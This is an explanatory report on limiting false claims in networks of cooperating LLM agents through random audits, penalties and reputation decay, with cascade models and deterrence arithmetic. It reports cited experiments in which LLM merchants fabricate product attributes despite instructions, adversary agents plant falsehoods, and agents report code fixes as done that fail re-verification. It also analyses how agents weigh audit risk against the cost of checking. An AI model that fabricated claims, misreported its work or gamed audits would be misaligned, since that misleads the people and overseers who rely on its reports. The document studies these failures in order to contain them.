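# Random audits, reputation decay and penalties for containing false claims in networks of AI agents

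## How false claims pass between cooperating agents, and the three levers

Random audits, penalties and reputation decay are three ways to limit the spread of false claims among cooperating AI agents. Tax offices and online marketplaces have long used versions of them on people. Networks of AI agents need something similar because one agent's output becomes another's input, so an unchecked false claim can reach many agents before a person notices it.

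An *agent* here is a large language model (LLM) running inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with tools such as a web search or a code editor, and the result returns to the model as new input. The study's definition of a multi-agent system covers any group of agents that can affect what the others do or know, whether through messages or a shared file. Such systems are new, and in mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that companies seldom connected agents by design, apart from coding tools that start several worker agents on parts of one job. Most evidence on false claims therefore comes from experiments and simulations.

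A *claim* is a statement that one agent sends another and that someone could check against evidence. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own proof, gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on order 81. The request relies on claims such as that the order exists and that the shop owes the customer the money. A digital signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that the sender's claims are true. If the receiving agent accepts a false claim, every agent downstream of it takes that claim as a premise. *Relaying* means passing on a claim received from another agent. A *cascade* is the chain of agents that adopt and relay a claim after one agent introduces it.

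### Why agents relay claims unchecked

Some reliance on others is unavoidable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people depend on testimony because nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, and that agents which consult other agents add new layers to this dependence. If every agent in a network re-verified everything it received, the network would lose most of the benefit of dividing the work.

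A *check* is an agent's own verification of a claim before relaying it, and it takes computation and time. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied checking in a puzzle game where each check of a partner's answer cost the agent a coin and each skipped check risked a fatal wrong answer. Agents checked a partner with a reliable record far less than one with no record, though a single early failure largely prevented this reduction. Checking a reliable partner less is reasonable, but it means that agents are least likely to catch the rare errors of a partner they trust.

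An agent that skips a check gets all of the saving, while much of the harm from a false claim falls on agents further along and on the people they serve. Economists call such a harm an externality. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) represents it by the share of the expected harm that each agent bears. When that share is zero, the agent loses nothing from the harm it causes. In the model of *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), the benefit of checking depends partly on how much an agent's neighbours check, so agents in a network with little checking have less reason to start.

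Developers train LLMs to be agreeable to users, and Reid and colleagues report that among other agents this becomes a tendency to go along with the apparent consensus. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how a statement invented by one model enters its neighbours' inputs, reappears in their outputs and seems more credible each time. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines published accounts of a similar incident outside the laboratory in 2026, in which a large group of agents organised much of its activity around the false claim that a scorer would inspect the transcripts of their work. Agents had found the idea in a document, one asserted it, another agreed, and agreement grew without any new evidence. Some agents signed their messages cryptographically, which let the others verify who had sent a message but not whether its claims were true.

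### Three sources of a false claim

Words like "honest", "lie" and "believe" describe conduct here. Simon treats a belief as a proposition that agents state and then act on, without assuming inner conviction, and that definition is enough for this purpose. False claims arise from honest error, careless relaying and deliberate lying, and penalties are not equally effective against all three.

An agent makes an *honest error* when it states or passes on something false despite following its instructions and making the checks they required. It may have retrieved a bad document, misread a good one, or hallucinated, meaning that it invented content. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with groups of three agents, none of which was told to deceive. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy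 by 12 to 43 percentage points. When one of the three agents had read such a passage, discussion brought no improvement over a simple majority vote among three agents that never communicated. A penalty cannot directly deter this kind of error, because the agent already behaved as required. Information helps more. In groups that decided by vote, a one-sentence warning that the material might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy.

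*Carelessness* covers skipping a check the agent could have made and rewording a claim so that it asserts more than it did. Cao and Dou (2026) measured the effects of rewording in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They passed claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted through five agents in a row. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" of the text it received, but had nothing to verify it against. When all five agents used the same model, the share of outputs still equivalent to the original claim fell from 75% after the first agent to 63% after the fifth. When each agent used a different model, that share fell from 94% to 31%, and unsupported additions grew from 6% to 59% of the content. More than half of the drop from 94% to 31% occurred at the handover to the fourth model, and the order of the models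 never varied, so mixing models may not have caused the drop. All five models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

A penalty can deter an agent from skipping a check, because skipping is a choice with a known saving that a large enough expected loss outweighs. For rewording, a simpler remedy is worth trying first. When Cao and Dou attached to each claim its source and a note of whether any evidence supported it, about 97% of outputs in the one-model chains remained equivalent after five agents, without any penalty.

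*Lying* means sending a claim that contradicts or goes beyond the information the agent holds, when the agent stands to gain by it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had LLM merchants write product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented 63 to 80% of the attributes they added, despite being told to be honest. In theory, penalties should work best against lying, because the liar is already weighing gain against loss. In the experiment, though, losing reputation and sales barely changed what the merchants wrote until the software followed each loss with a short note prompting the merchant to reconsider what might have caused it, and kept that note visible to the merchant afterwards. Fabrication then fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 in the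 other two, compared with merchants that faced no penalty. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that models responded strongly to audit incentives that the experimenters made explicit, and more weakly when the incentives had to emerge over repeated rounds. A penalty is unlikely to deter lying unless it reaches the model's input in a form the model can use.

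In a real cascade, deception and honest error mix because honest agents repeat other agents' lies in good faith. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes fabricators planting claims that honest agents accept, remember and republish, and *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports that honest agents may keep relaying false evidence after the deceiver has left. Punishing only the liar doesn't stop those agents, so relaying has to be penalized too. A *penalty for unverified relaying* punishes an agent for passing on a claim without checking it, while a *penalty for false relaying* punishes it for passing on a claim that turns out to be false. Only the penalty for false relaying applies to an agent that checked a claim but missed the fault.

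### The levers and the loop that joins them

An *audit* is an inspection of a relayed claim by a person, program or model other than the agent that relayed it. The *audit probability*, *a*, is the chance that the auditor picks a given relayed claim. Inspecting every claim would repeat the work that agents save by not checking, so auditors inspect only some claims, chosen at random so that agents can't learn which ones are safe to neglect. Auditors sometimes miss faults and sometimes raise false alarms. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the chance that an audit flags a real fault, and the *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the chance that it flags conduct without fault.

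The *penalty*, *F*, is the loss the system imposes on an agent when an audit finds a fault. It is measured in the same units as the cost of a check, so that it can be compared with the gain from skipping one. In practice it might be a deduction from the agent's payment or a deposit.

*Reputation* is a score, built from an agent's record, that determines how much others trust the agent or give it work. The *decay factor*, *λ*, is the share of that score that survives from one period to the next. Aiersilan and Savitt, whose SWARM simulation implements all three levers, multiply each score by *λ* at the end of every period so that agents cannot rely indefinitely on past good conduct. Without new contributions, a score keeps about 60% of its value after ten periods at *λ* = 0.95, and about 20% at *λ* = 0.85. Where scores can go below zero, a lower *λ* also makes old offences fade faster.

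The levers form a loop. An audit produces a finding, which triggers a penalty and changes the agent's reputation, and the new reputation affects whom other agents believe. Fewer agents then accept the next claim, true or false, from an agent with a poor score, and that agent may lose work, which is a further penalty. *AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in markets for generative AI, gives a rough idea of how much reputation adds. In its simulation of 100 agents with a 10% audit probability, adding reputation to financial penalties increased honesty about as much as raising the audit probability to 14% would have.

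Reputation can also influence audits, though papers differ on how to treat trusted agents. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) suggests, as future work, letting the audit probability fall toward zero for agents with a long truthful record, which would save effort. Yang and colleagues instead made their penalty grow with reputation, because trusted sellers attract less scrutiny while reaching more buyers. Both approaches require agents to keep one identity from period to period. If an agent can return under a new name, as Reid and colleagues warn, its record no longer constrains it.

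### Deterrence and interception

An audit works through *deterrence*, which changes what agents do because they might be audited, and *interception*, which stops the particular claim the auditor picked. The closest established distinction in risk management is between prevention controls, which act before a failure, and recovery controls, which limit a failure already under way.

Interception and deterrence respond to different settings. If auditors pick one relayed claim in ten and detect 90% of faults, they catch 9% of the false claims that agents relay, and increasing the penalty won't change that figure. Deterrence depends on the loss an agent can expect, so a heavier penalty can make up for rarer audits, within limits. An audit that finishes after the recipients have acted can still deter, but it intercepts nothing. Interception also works on honest errors and on agents that ignore incentives,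 because it only requires the auditor to find the fault in time.

A lower reputation can contain harm without either effect. In Yang and colleagues' market, the penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of merchants with low ratings, whether or not those merchants became honest.

### A worked example

The numbers below describe an imaginary network. They are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

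| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents in the network | 100 |
| Cost of a check to the agent | 1 |
| Share of false claims that a check catches | 90% |
| Share of incoming claims that are false | 10% |
| Agent's earnings per claim handled, relayed or rejected | 1.5 |
| Detection rate of an audit, *d* | 0.9 |
| False-alarm rate of an audit, *f* | 0.05 |
| Agents to which each relaying agent sends a claim | 3 |
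| Chance that each recipient adopts and relays it | 0.5 |

The agent earns 1.5 whether it relays a claim or rejects it, so the pay gives it no reason to prefer false claims. Its only temptation is to skip checking, which costs 1 per claim and leaves an agent that always checks with 0.5. Over 100 incoming claims, 10 of them false, an agent that never checks relays all 10 false claims, while one that always checks relays 1. The agent that checks spends 100 to stop 9 false claims, about 11 for each, and without any of the levers it gets nothing back. Each agent that relays a false claim leads 1.5 others on average to relay it too, which is enough for the claim to keep spreading.

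The assumed adoption rate of 0.5 is toward the upper end of the range Becker and colleagues measured. When the misinformed agent spoke last, its peers adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The assumed 10% share of false claims may be too low. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-verified ten fixes that agents in a working system had reported as done, and 40% of the claims about code failed, though a sample that small could easily mislead.

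## Measuring how far a false claim spreads without intervention

The *reproduction number*, *R*, is the average number of new agents that adopt and relay a false claim after getting it from one agent. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. A claim dies out by itself if *R* is below 1, but can keep spreading until it runs short of new agents if *R* is above 1. Estimating *R* before any intervention shows how much audits, reputation decay and penalties must lower it to contain the claim.

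### The reproduction number and the size of a cascade

In the worked example each relaying agent sends a claim to 3 others, and each recipient adopts and relays it with probability 0.5:

*R* = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

The agent that introduces a false claim therefore leads an average of 1.5 others to relay it, followed by 2.25 in the next generation and about 3.4 in the one after. Growth slows as messages start to reach agents that already hold the claim. Once a third of the network has relayed it, each relaying agent converts only one new agent on average (1.5 × 2/3), and each later generation is smaller than the last. If agents pick recipients at random and relay a claim at most once, the share *z* of the network that a large cascade reaches satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−1.5*z*), where e^(−1.5*z*) is the chance that an agent escapes conversion. This gives about 58 of the 100 agents. One time in eight,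 none of the first three recipients adopts the claim. Including later generations, about 24% of false claims die out early by chance.

When *R* is below 1, the generations shrink and their sum is finite:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The mean cascade size, counting the agent that introduced the claim, is 2 agents at *R* = 0.5 and 10 at *R* = 0.9.

Checking lowers *R*. Suppose a share *v* of agents check every claim before relaying it, and checking catches 90% of false claims. Then *R* = 1.5(1 − 0.9*v*), which falls below 1 when more than about 37% of agents check, and the cascade dies out.

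| Share of agents that check | *R* | Mean cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | no finite value from the formula |
| 40% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 5.7 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 1.2 |

Most of the benefit comes just past the threshold. Raising the share of agents that check claims from 40% to 50% prevents about 19 conversions per false claim, and raising it from 50% to 100% prevents fewer than 5 more. The figure of 25 is somewhat too high for a network of 100, because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of new agents. The calculation also assumes that the checking agents are scattered at random. If they are clustered in one part of the network, a false claim can still spread through the rest.

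### Reading a cascade from message logs

In a real system, nobody knows the adoption probability in advance, so an operator has to estimate it from the messages agents send. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) offers a model for this, called SEICS. It tracks one false claim, chosen beforehand, and assigns each agent to one of four states based on its messages, without guessing what the agent "believes": susceptible, exposed, infectious or corrected. The final S in the name means that corrected agents can become susceptible again.

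| State | What the log shows | Moves out of the state |
|---|---|---|
| S, susceptible | The agent's current record contains neither the claim nor a correction of it | To E on receiving the claim; to C by verifying in advance (rate *u*) |
| E, exposed | The agent has received the claim but hasn't asserted it or passed it on | To I by adopting it (rate *σ*); to C by rejecting it (rate *r*) |
| I, infectious | The agent asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true | To C by correcting itself (rate *γ*) |
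| C, corrected | The agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it | To S on losing that evidence (rate *ω*) |

An agent that receives the claim and stays silent counts as exposed, since silence doesn't show rejection. An agent that acts on the claim, for instance by issuing a refund, counts as infectious even if it never repeats the claim. Each rate is the number of moves from one state to another divided by the total time agents spent in the first state. Forty adoptions over a combined 200 minutes of exposure across all agents would give *σ* = 0.2 per minute. Recognising the claim is likely to be the hardest step in practice. Agents reword what they pass on, as Cao and Dou's chains showed, so the operator has to match messages by meaning, which introduces errors.

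If all agents behave alike and each has *k* contacts, the rates combine into

*R* = *k* × *τ* × *s*₀ × *σ*/(*σ* + *r*)

Here *τ* is the total exposure a relaying agent delivers to one contact before it corrects itself, *s*₀ = *ω*/(*u* + *ω*) is the share of agents susceptible when the claim arrives, and the last factor is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. In the worked example *k* is 3 and the other factors multiply to 0.5. Verifying in advance reduces spread by lowering *s*₀, rejecting on receipt by lowering the adoption chance, and correcting afterwards by lowering *τ*. Agents also need to retain corrections, because if they lose them as fast as they verify (*u* = *ω*), half of the agents are susceptible at any time.

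When agents differ, Niu and colleagues replace the single product with a matrix. Each entry is the expected number of times that one agent's relaying leads a particular other agent to relay the claim. *R* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the factor by which the cascade grows per generation once each agent's share of the relays stops changing.

Extra links raise *R* if every link carries the same amount of communication. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its contacts, *R* stays the same in this model, provided that agents are equally susceptible. Fewer links also give each agent fewer independent answers to compare. In the paper's illustrative calculation for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. At the highest of three assumed levels of susceptibility, every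 network where agents have that many neighbours has *R* above 1.

*R* = 1 is a less sharp boundary in a small network than the formula suggests. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 cascades among 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents relayed the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at *R* = 0.64, in 19.6% at *R* = 1.2 and in 58.4% at *R* = 2.4. When a fixed message budget held *R* at 1.2, the outbreak rate still varied from 15.8% to 28.2% as the number of links changed. An operator should therefore record both *R* and how often large cascades occur.

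They also ran the process with six instances of an LLM, grok-4.3, planting a false answer in one instance and counting how many of its immediate neighbours accepted it. Over 36 tasks the average was 0.67 when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 when all agents were connected. These results are weak evidence of how easily LLMs adopt false claims from each other. The prompt gave each agent a reliability figure for its own source and one for the neighbour's report, and in all 420 decisions the model chose the answer with the higher figure. Two of the six sources had a lower figure than the report, so an adoption rate of one third was built into the design. When all agents were connected, the false answer stopped spreading after one step despite the average of 1.67, because the first agent had already reached everyone. By then a third of the other agents had accepted it.

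### A coarser model based on error rates

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* models spread without following any single claim. For each agent and each round of discussion, it takes the share of the agent's claims that are unsupported and incorrect. With these shares collected in a list *H*, the model is

*H*(*t* + 1) = *P* *H*(*t*) + *ε*

Each entry of the matrix *P* is the influence of one agent on another. It rises with the sender's confidence and structural weight in the network, and falls with the disagreement between the two agents. The term *ε* covers random variation and new errors that agents invent. An operator can apply this model by fact-checking each agent's output every round, without tracing who told what to whom. But the operator can't tell from a rising error share whether agents copied old errors or made up new ones. Unlike SEICS, the model also has no separate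 state for correction.

The paper gives two measures of growth from *P*, and they can disagree. One is the largest eigenvalue. The other, which the paper calls the reproduction number, is the average row sum, or the total influence that an average agent receives. In a network of six agents where one hub is linked to the other five, with an influence of 0.5 in each direction along every link, the average row sum is 0.83, which suggests that errors fade. But the largest eigenvalue is 0.5 × √5, or 1.12, so errors grow. The average gives the hub no more weight than any other agent, so the eigenvalue is the safer measure in a network with hubs.

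In the paper's experiments, six agents built on three LLMs discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Under attack and without defence, the reported reproduction number was 0.86 when agents formed a ring, 1.13 when all were connected and 1.21 in a network with hubs. It also rose with the length of the discussion, from 0.78 after one round to 1.32 after ten. In the ring, the share of false claims grew by 18% between the first and last rounds even though the reproduction number was below 1. This can happen because fresh errors can enter every round, so a value below 1 doesn't guarantee a falling error rate.

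The order of the three networks is plausible, but the absolute values deserve little weight. The paper gives the reproduction number without an attack as 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another. It also reports cascade sizes of up to 7.6 without defining cascade size, although its standard system has only six agents.

### What happens when LLM agents exchange false claims

Becker and colleagues measured spread among agents that weren't told how reliable each source was. An LLM wrote false passages, each pointing to a wrong answer to a particular question on commonsense, facts or morals. None, one, two or all three copies of a model read the passage, then the three debated the question over three to five turns and voted. For comparison, the researchers took the majority of three independent answers from the same model, with the same number exposed to the passage. Most of the loss in accuracy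 came from the false content, as irrelevant passages and filler text of similar length changed a single agent's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, with one exception.

Whether debate corrected the error depended on how many agents had read the passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was no better than the independent vote, and was 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded peers who would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points, though one of the three models gained much less than the others. But a group whose members had all read the passage still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing false. In larger debates with five agents, only 10 to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. When the group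 got the answer right, the informed majority had mostly outvoted these agents rather than convinced them.

The misinformed agent's answer spread because the agent disagreed with its peers so often, not because it was unusually persuasive. It disagreed with 50 to 93% of them, compared with 7 to 39% for an uninformed agent. Peers that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's. Peers switched to its answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, a rough counterpart of *R* for a group with only two peers to convert.

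Speaking order also made a large difference. The adoption rates of 24 to 62% quoted with the worked example are for a misinformed agent that spoke last. When it spoke first, peers adopted its answer in at most 17% of cases. With three contacts per agent, *R* would be between 0.7 and 1.9 if the misinformed agent spoke last, and at most 0.5 if it spoke first. The order of messages could determine whether a claim spreads or dies out. These rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday errors, because the debates used only passages that two other LLMs had confirmed as misleading.

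*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) tested deliberate falsehoods in larger networks. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini had to schedule meetings while a growing number of adversaries repeatedly broadcast the same false claim, for example that one agent was away all week. The paper compared six kinds of network: fully connected, a single line, a star around one hub, and three random types. In most of them, the share of agents holding the false belief rose roughly linearly with the number of adversaries. The quality of the final schedule fell less than the accuracy of the agents' beliefs.

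Weak onward relaying would produce a straight line. When *R* is below 1, each adversary starts its own small cascade, and the total spread is the sum of these cascades. When *R* is above 1, the first few adversaries would reach much of the network, and later ones would add little. However, the result doesn't prove that *R* was low, because the adversaries also repeated themselves. Nakamura and colleagues interpret the pattern as an effect of volume, with agents coming to believe what they heard most.

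In a second version, each adversary lied about a different agent. This harmed the schedule more but convinced fewer agents, and belief in the false claims often stayed low in the fully connected and star networks. The researchers attribute this to short paths, which let agents compare a claim with what their neighbours know. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, however, found that fully connected networks spread errors more than rings did. Links carry corrections as well as false claims, and the net effect probably depends on whether a nearby agent knows the truth. In the scheduling task, the agent being lied about always knew its own calendar. When Nakamura and colleagues showed all agents an unalterable record of that agent's availability, acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none.

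### Informational cascades: copying that is rational

Agents can also converge on a falsehood even when each one reasons correctly. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this in 1992 for people who make the same decision one after another. Economists call it an *informational cascade*. This term is narrower than the earlier definition of *cascade*, which covers any chain of agents relaying a claim.

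Suppose each agent has private evidence that points to the truth 70% of the time. The agents announce their conclusions in turn, and each one hears the earlier conclusions but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agree, the third should side with them even when its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its announcement then reveals nothing about its own evidence, so every later agent is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their conclusions cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both agents in a pair are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09, so the whole group settles on the wrong answer in about 16% of cases (0.09/0.58). A majority vote of 100 agents that had never heard each other would almost never be wrong.

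In the infection model of contagion, every message has some chance of converting the recipient, regardless of the evidence the recipient holds. In an informational cascade, a single message may change nothing, and then one more makes copying the best choice for every agent that follows. Contagion slows when agents have fewer contacts or reject more claims, while an informational cascade breaks when agents share their evidence along with their conclusions. Even a long cascade is fragile because it depends on the evidence of only two agents.

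*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) starts from the same theory and studies whether LLM agents that see each other's choices drift away from their independent judgements. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on agents that decide on applications one after another, offers a practical test. It counts a cascade when the positions of earlier agents predict the final decision better than the evidence in the application does. It reports that small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. High agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, since instances of one model tend to read the same evidence similarly. An operator can separate the two explanations by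 giving each agent the evidence without the earlier conclusions and counting how many answers change.

### Does the spread resemble an infection?

The formula *R* = 3 × 0.5 assumes that every message has the same chance of converting its recipient. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) tested this assumption in simulated social networks, where each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post and then decided whether to share it. The chance of sharing depended on the number of sharers and the content of the post, and predictions that ignored the number of sharers failed. When the researchers measured a single agent's response to each number of sharers and put those values into the standard theory of cascades on networks, they correctly predicted whether posts spread in the full simulations and how many initial sharers a post needed to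 spread widely.

The infection model is therefore usable, but it may need more than one adoption probability. Suppose an agent adopts a claim with probability 0.2 after hearing it from one sender and 0.8 after hearing it from two. A claim planted with one agent has *R* = 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and reaches 2.5 agents on average. If the claim is planted with twenty agents at once, many recipients will hear it from two senders, and it may spread through a network that looked safe when it was planted with only one.

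Claims also change as agents pass them on, which a simple infection model leaves out. In the position paper's application chains, later agents took hedged wording such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" as a sign of hidden risk, and denials rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data. A log that tracks only the original claim would not show the harsher claim that replaced it.

Given these results, an operator measuring the baseline should plant claims known to be false in a test copy of the network, starting some with a single agent and others with several at once, and vary the order in which agents speak. The log should record how many different senders had passed the claim to each recipient before that agent adopted or rejected it. The estimate of *R* should come from the first few generations, while there are still plenty of new agents for the claim to reach. If outcomes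 vary as much as in the worked example, about a dozen relaying agents are enough to tell an *R* of 1.5 from 1, but estimating *R* to within 0.1 takes roughly 290.

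## Choosing the audit probability

Deterrence depends on an agent's expected loss, so an operator must know how large a penalty the agents can bear before choosing an audit probability.

### The deterrence condition

Take a penalty for unverified relaying. The auditor picks a relayed claim with probability *a* and looks for evidence that the agent checked it, for instance in the agent's log of tool calls. A missing check is a fault. An agent that skips the check faces an expected loss of *adF*. An agent that makes the check pays its cost, *c*, and still risks a false alarm, so its expected loss is *c* + *afF*. Checking is the cheaper option when *c* + *afF* ≤ *adF*, which rearranges to

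*a*(*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ *c*

The false-alarm rate matters because a penalty that falls equally on checked and unchecked claims gives agents no reason to check. In the worked example, *c* is 1, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05, so *aF* must be at least 1.18. An agent that checks relays only 91 of every 100 claims and so faces slightly fewer audits, which lowers the required penalty by less than 1%. A penalty for relaying false claims needs a separate calculation because most unchecked claims are true and would not incur it.

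| Audit probability | Smallest penalty that deters | Claims an agent must handle to earn that sum | *R* if agents don't change their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59 | 118 | 1.47 |
| 10% | 11.8 | 24 | 1.37 |
| 25% | 4.7 | 9 | 1.16 |
| 37% | 3.2 | 6 | 1.00 |

The third column uses the 0.5 per claim that an agent keeps after paying for a check. The last column shows the effect of interception alone, assuming that the auditor finishes before recipients act and withdraws every claim it flags, so that *R* = 1.5(1 − 0.9*a*). Auditing 10% of claims leaves *R* at about 1.37, so false claims still spread. The auditor must inspect about 37% of claims to bring *R* below 1, whatever the penalty.

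Deterrence can achieve much more with the same audits. If a penalty of 12 at a 10% audit probability persuades every agent to check, *R* falls to 0.15. With a penalty of 11, no agent has a reason to check, and *R* stays at 1.37. The change is this abrupt because we assume that every agent has the same cost of checking. If costs were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a penalty of about 10 would persuade the 37% of agents needed to bring *R* down to 1, and a penalty of nearly 18 would persuade them all. An operator who doubts that the agents respond to penalties at all should plan using the last column of the table.

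### Rare audits with large penalties

Auditing 2% of claims with a penalty of 59 deters as well as auditing 25% with a penalty of 4.7, and takes about a twelfth of the audits. *Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1968), makes the general case for rarer checks and larger penalties. It counts three losses to society: the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. If offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they respond only to the average loss they expect, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged but saves money on police and courts. Repeating this step lowers the total loss further, so the loss is smallest when the probability is close to zero and the punishment is very large. If offenders dislike risk, each step also reduces offences, because a rare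 large loss deters them more than frequent small ones.

The argument is strongest for fines. Becker observed that a fine costs society almost nothing beyond the cost of collecting it, because someone else receives the money, while imprisonment uses up resources. Suspending a capable agent is closer to imprisonment, since the network loses the agent's work.

Becker cited evidence suggesting that offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his theory, that means they like risk, and the best policy then generally combines a moderate probability of conviction with a moderate punishment. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. An operator may be just as reluctant to impose a ruinous penalty on a useful agent, in which case the effective detection rate falls as the penalty rises.

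For AI agents, the trade-off has three further limits. The first is how much an agent can lose. If an agent has posted a deposit of 20 and has nothing else at stake, the smallest audit probability that deters it is 1/(0.85 × 20), or 5.9%. With a deposit of 5, it is 23.5%. It is therefore easiest to start with the largest penalty the operator can collect and calculate the audit probability from that.

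*An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (Ertemel, 2026) derives a similar formula for people who may exaggerate their claims to a limited fund. The lowest audit probability that deters a false claim is the gain from it divided by the sum of the gain and the sanction. The gain appears in the denominator because a claimant who is caught loses it in addition to facing the sanction, whereas an agent caught skipping a check keeps the computation it saved. In both cases, the required probability approaches zero as the sanction grows. Ertemel treats the sanction as fixed or bounded because real institutions limit it.

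Ertemel also shows that whether audits deter false claims may depend on how the auditor selects claimants, as well as on the audit probability. In one example, two claimants are each entitled to 1, each can falsely claim 3, the fund holds 4 and the sanction is 1. The formula gives an audit probability of one half. If both lie and the auditor decides independently whether to audit each one, a liar receives 2 when neither is audited, 3 when only the other is, and nothing otherwise. The average payoff from lying is then 1.25, compared with 1 for honesty. If the auditor instead inspects either both or neither, with the same probability, lying averages exactly 1. This problem doesn't arise when agents are paid a fixed rate per claim, as in the worked example. If agents compete for a fixed pool of work or bonuses, though, auditing whole batches at random may deter false claims where independent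 draws at the same rate fail.

False alarms also limit how low the audit probability can be set, because rarer audits require larger penalties, which make careful agents' losses less predictable. At the smallest penalty that deters, an agent that always checks loses about 0.06 per relayed claim to false alarms, whatever the audit probability, or an average of 59 over 1,000 relayed claims. At a 25% audit probability, such an agent receives about a dozen penalties of 4.7, so most careful agents lose similar amounts. At 2%, it receives an average of one penalty of 59, so about 37% of careful agents lose nothing and 26% lose 118 or more.

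An inaccurate auditor makes matters worse at any audit probability. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.3, the penalty needed for deterrence would take a careful agent's entire 0.5 per claim, and the agent would do better to leave the network. No choice of *a* and *F* can then both deter carelessness and keep careful agents in the network, so the auditor must first become more accurate.

Finally, agents may misjudge small probabilities, whereas the deterrence condition assumes that they weigh a 2% chance of an audit correctly. An agent that judged by its own record would often see no risk. At a 2% audit probability, an agent that never checks has a 40% chance of getting through 50 claims without a penalty. At 25%, the chance is about 3 in a million. Language models may be especially prone to this, since they responded less to unstated incentives in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor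 Explanations in LLMs*. Stating the audit probability and the penalty in the agent's instructions is an easy precaution, but whether a model treats a 2% chance of losing 59 like a 25% chance of losing 4.7 would need to be tested.

### When the auditor cannot commit to a rate

So far, the operator has set a fixed audit probability. In practice, an auditor may decide each day whether to audit, based on how many faults it expects to find. The *inspection game* models this decision. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the game for citizens and police. The table below applies it to an agent and an auditor whose audits make no errors. Each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by *K*, and catching a fault raises it by *G*, where *G* is larger than *K*. The agent's payoffs are measured relative to its payoff from making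 the check.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the check | Agent: 1 − *F*; auditor: *G* − *K* | Agent: 1; auditor: 0 |
| Agent checks | Agent: 0; auditor: −*K* | Agent: 0; auditor: 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable if *F* is above 1. If the auditor always audits, the agent checks. Audits then find nothing, so the auditor stops. The agent then stops checking, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The agent is indifferent when *a* = 1/*F*, and the auditor is indifferent when the share of unchecked claims equals *K*/*G*.

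The penalty affects only the audit rate, as Tsebelis (1990) concluded in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. When the penalty rises, agents check more, so the auditor finds fewer faults and audits less, until skipping checks is as attractive as before. Misconduct ends up at its original level, with fewer audits.

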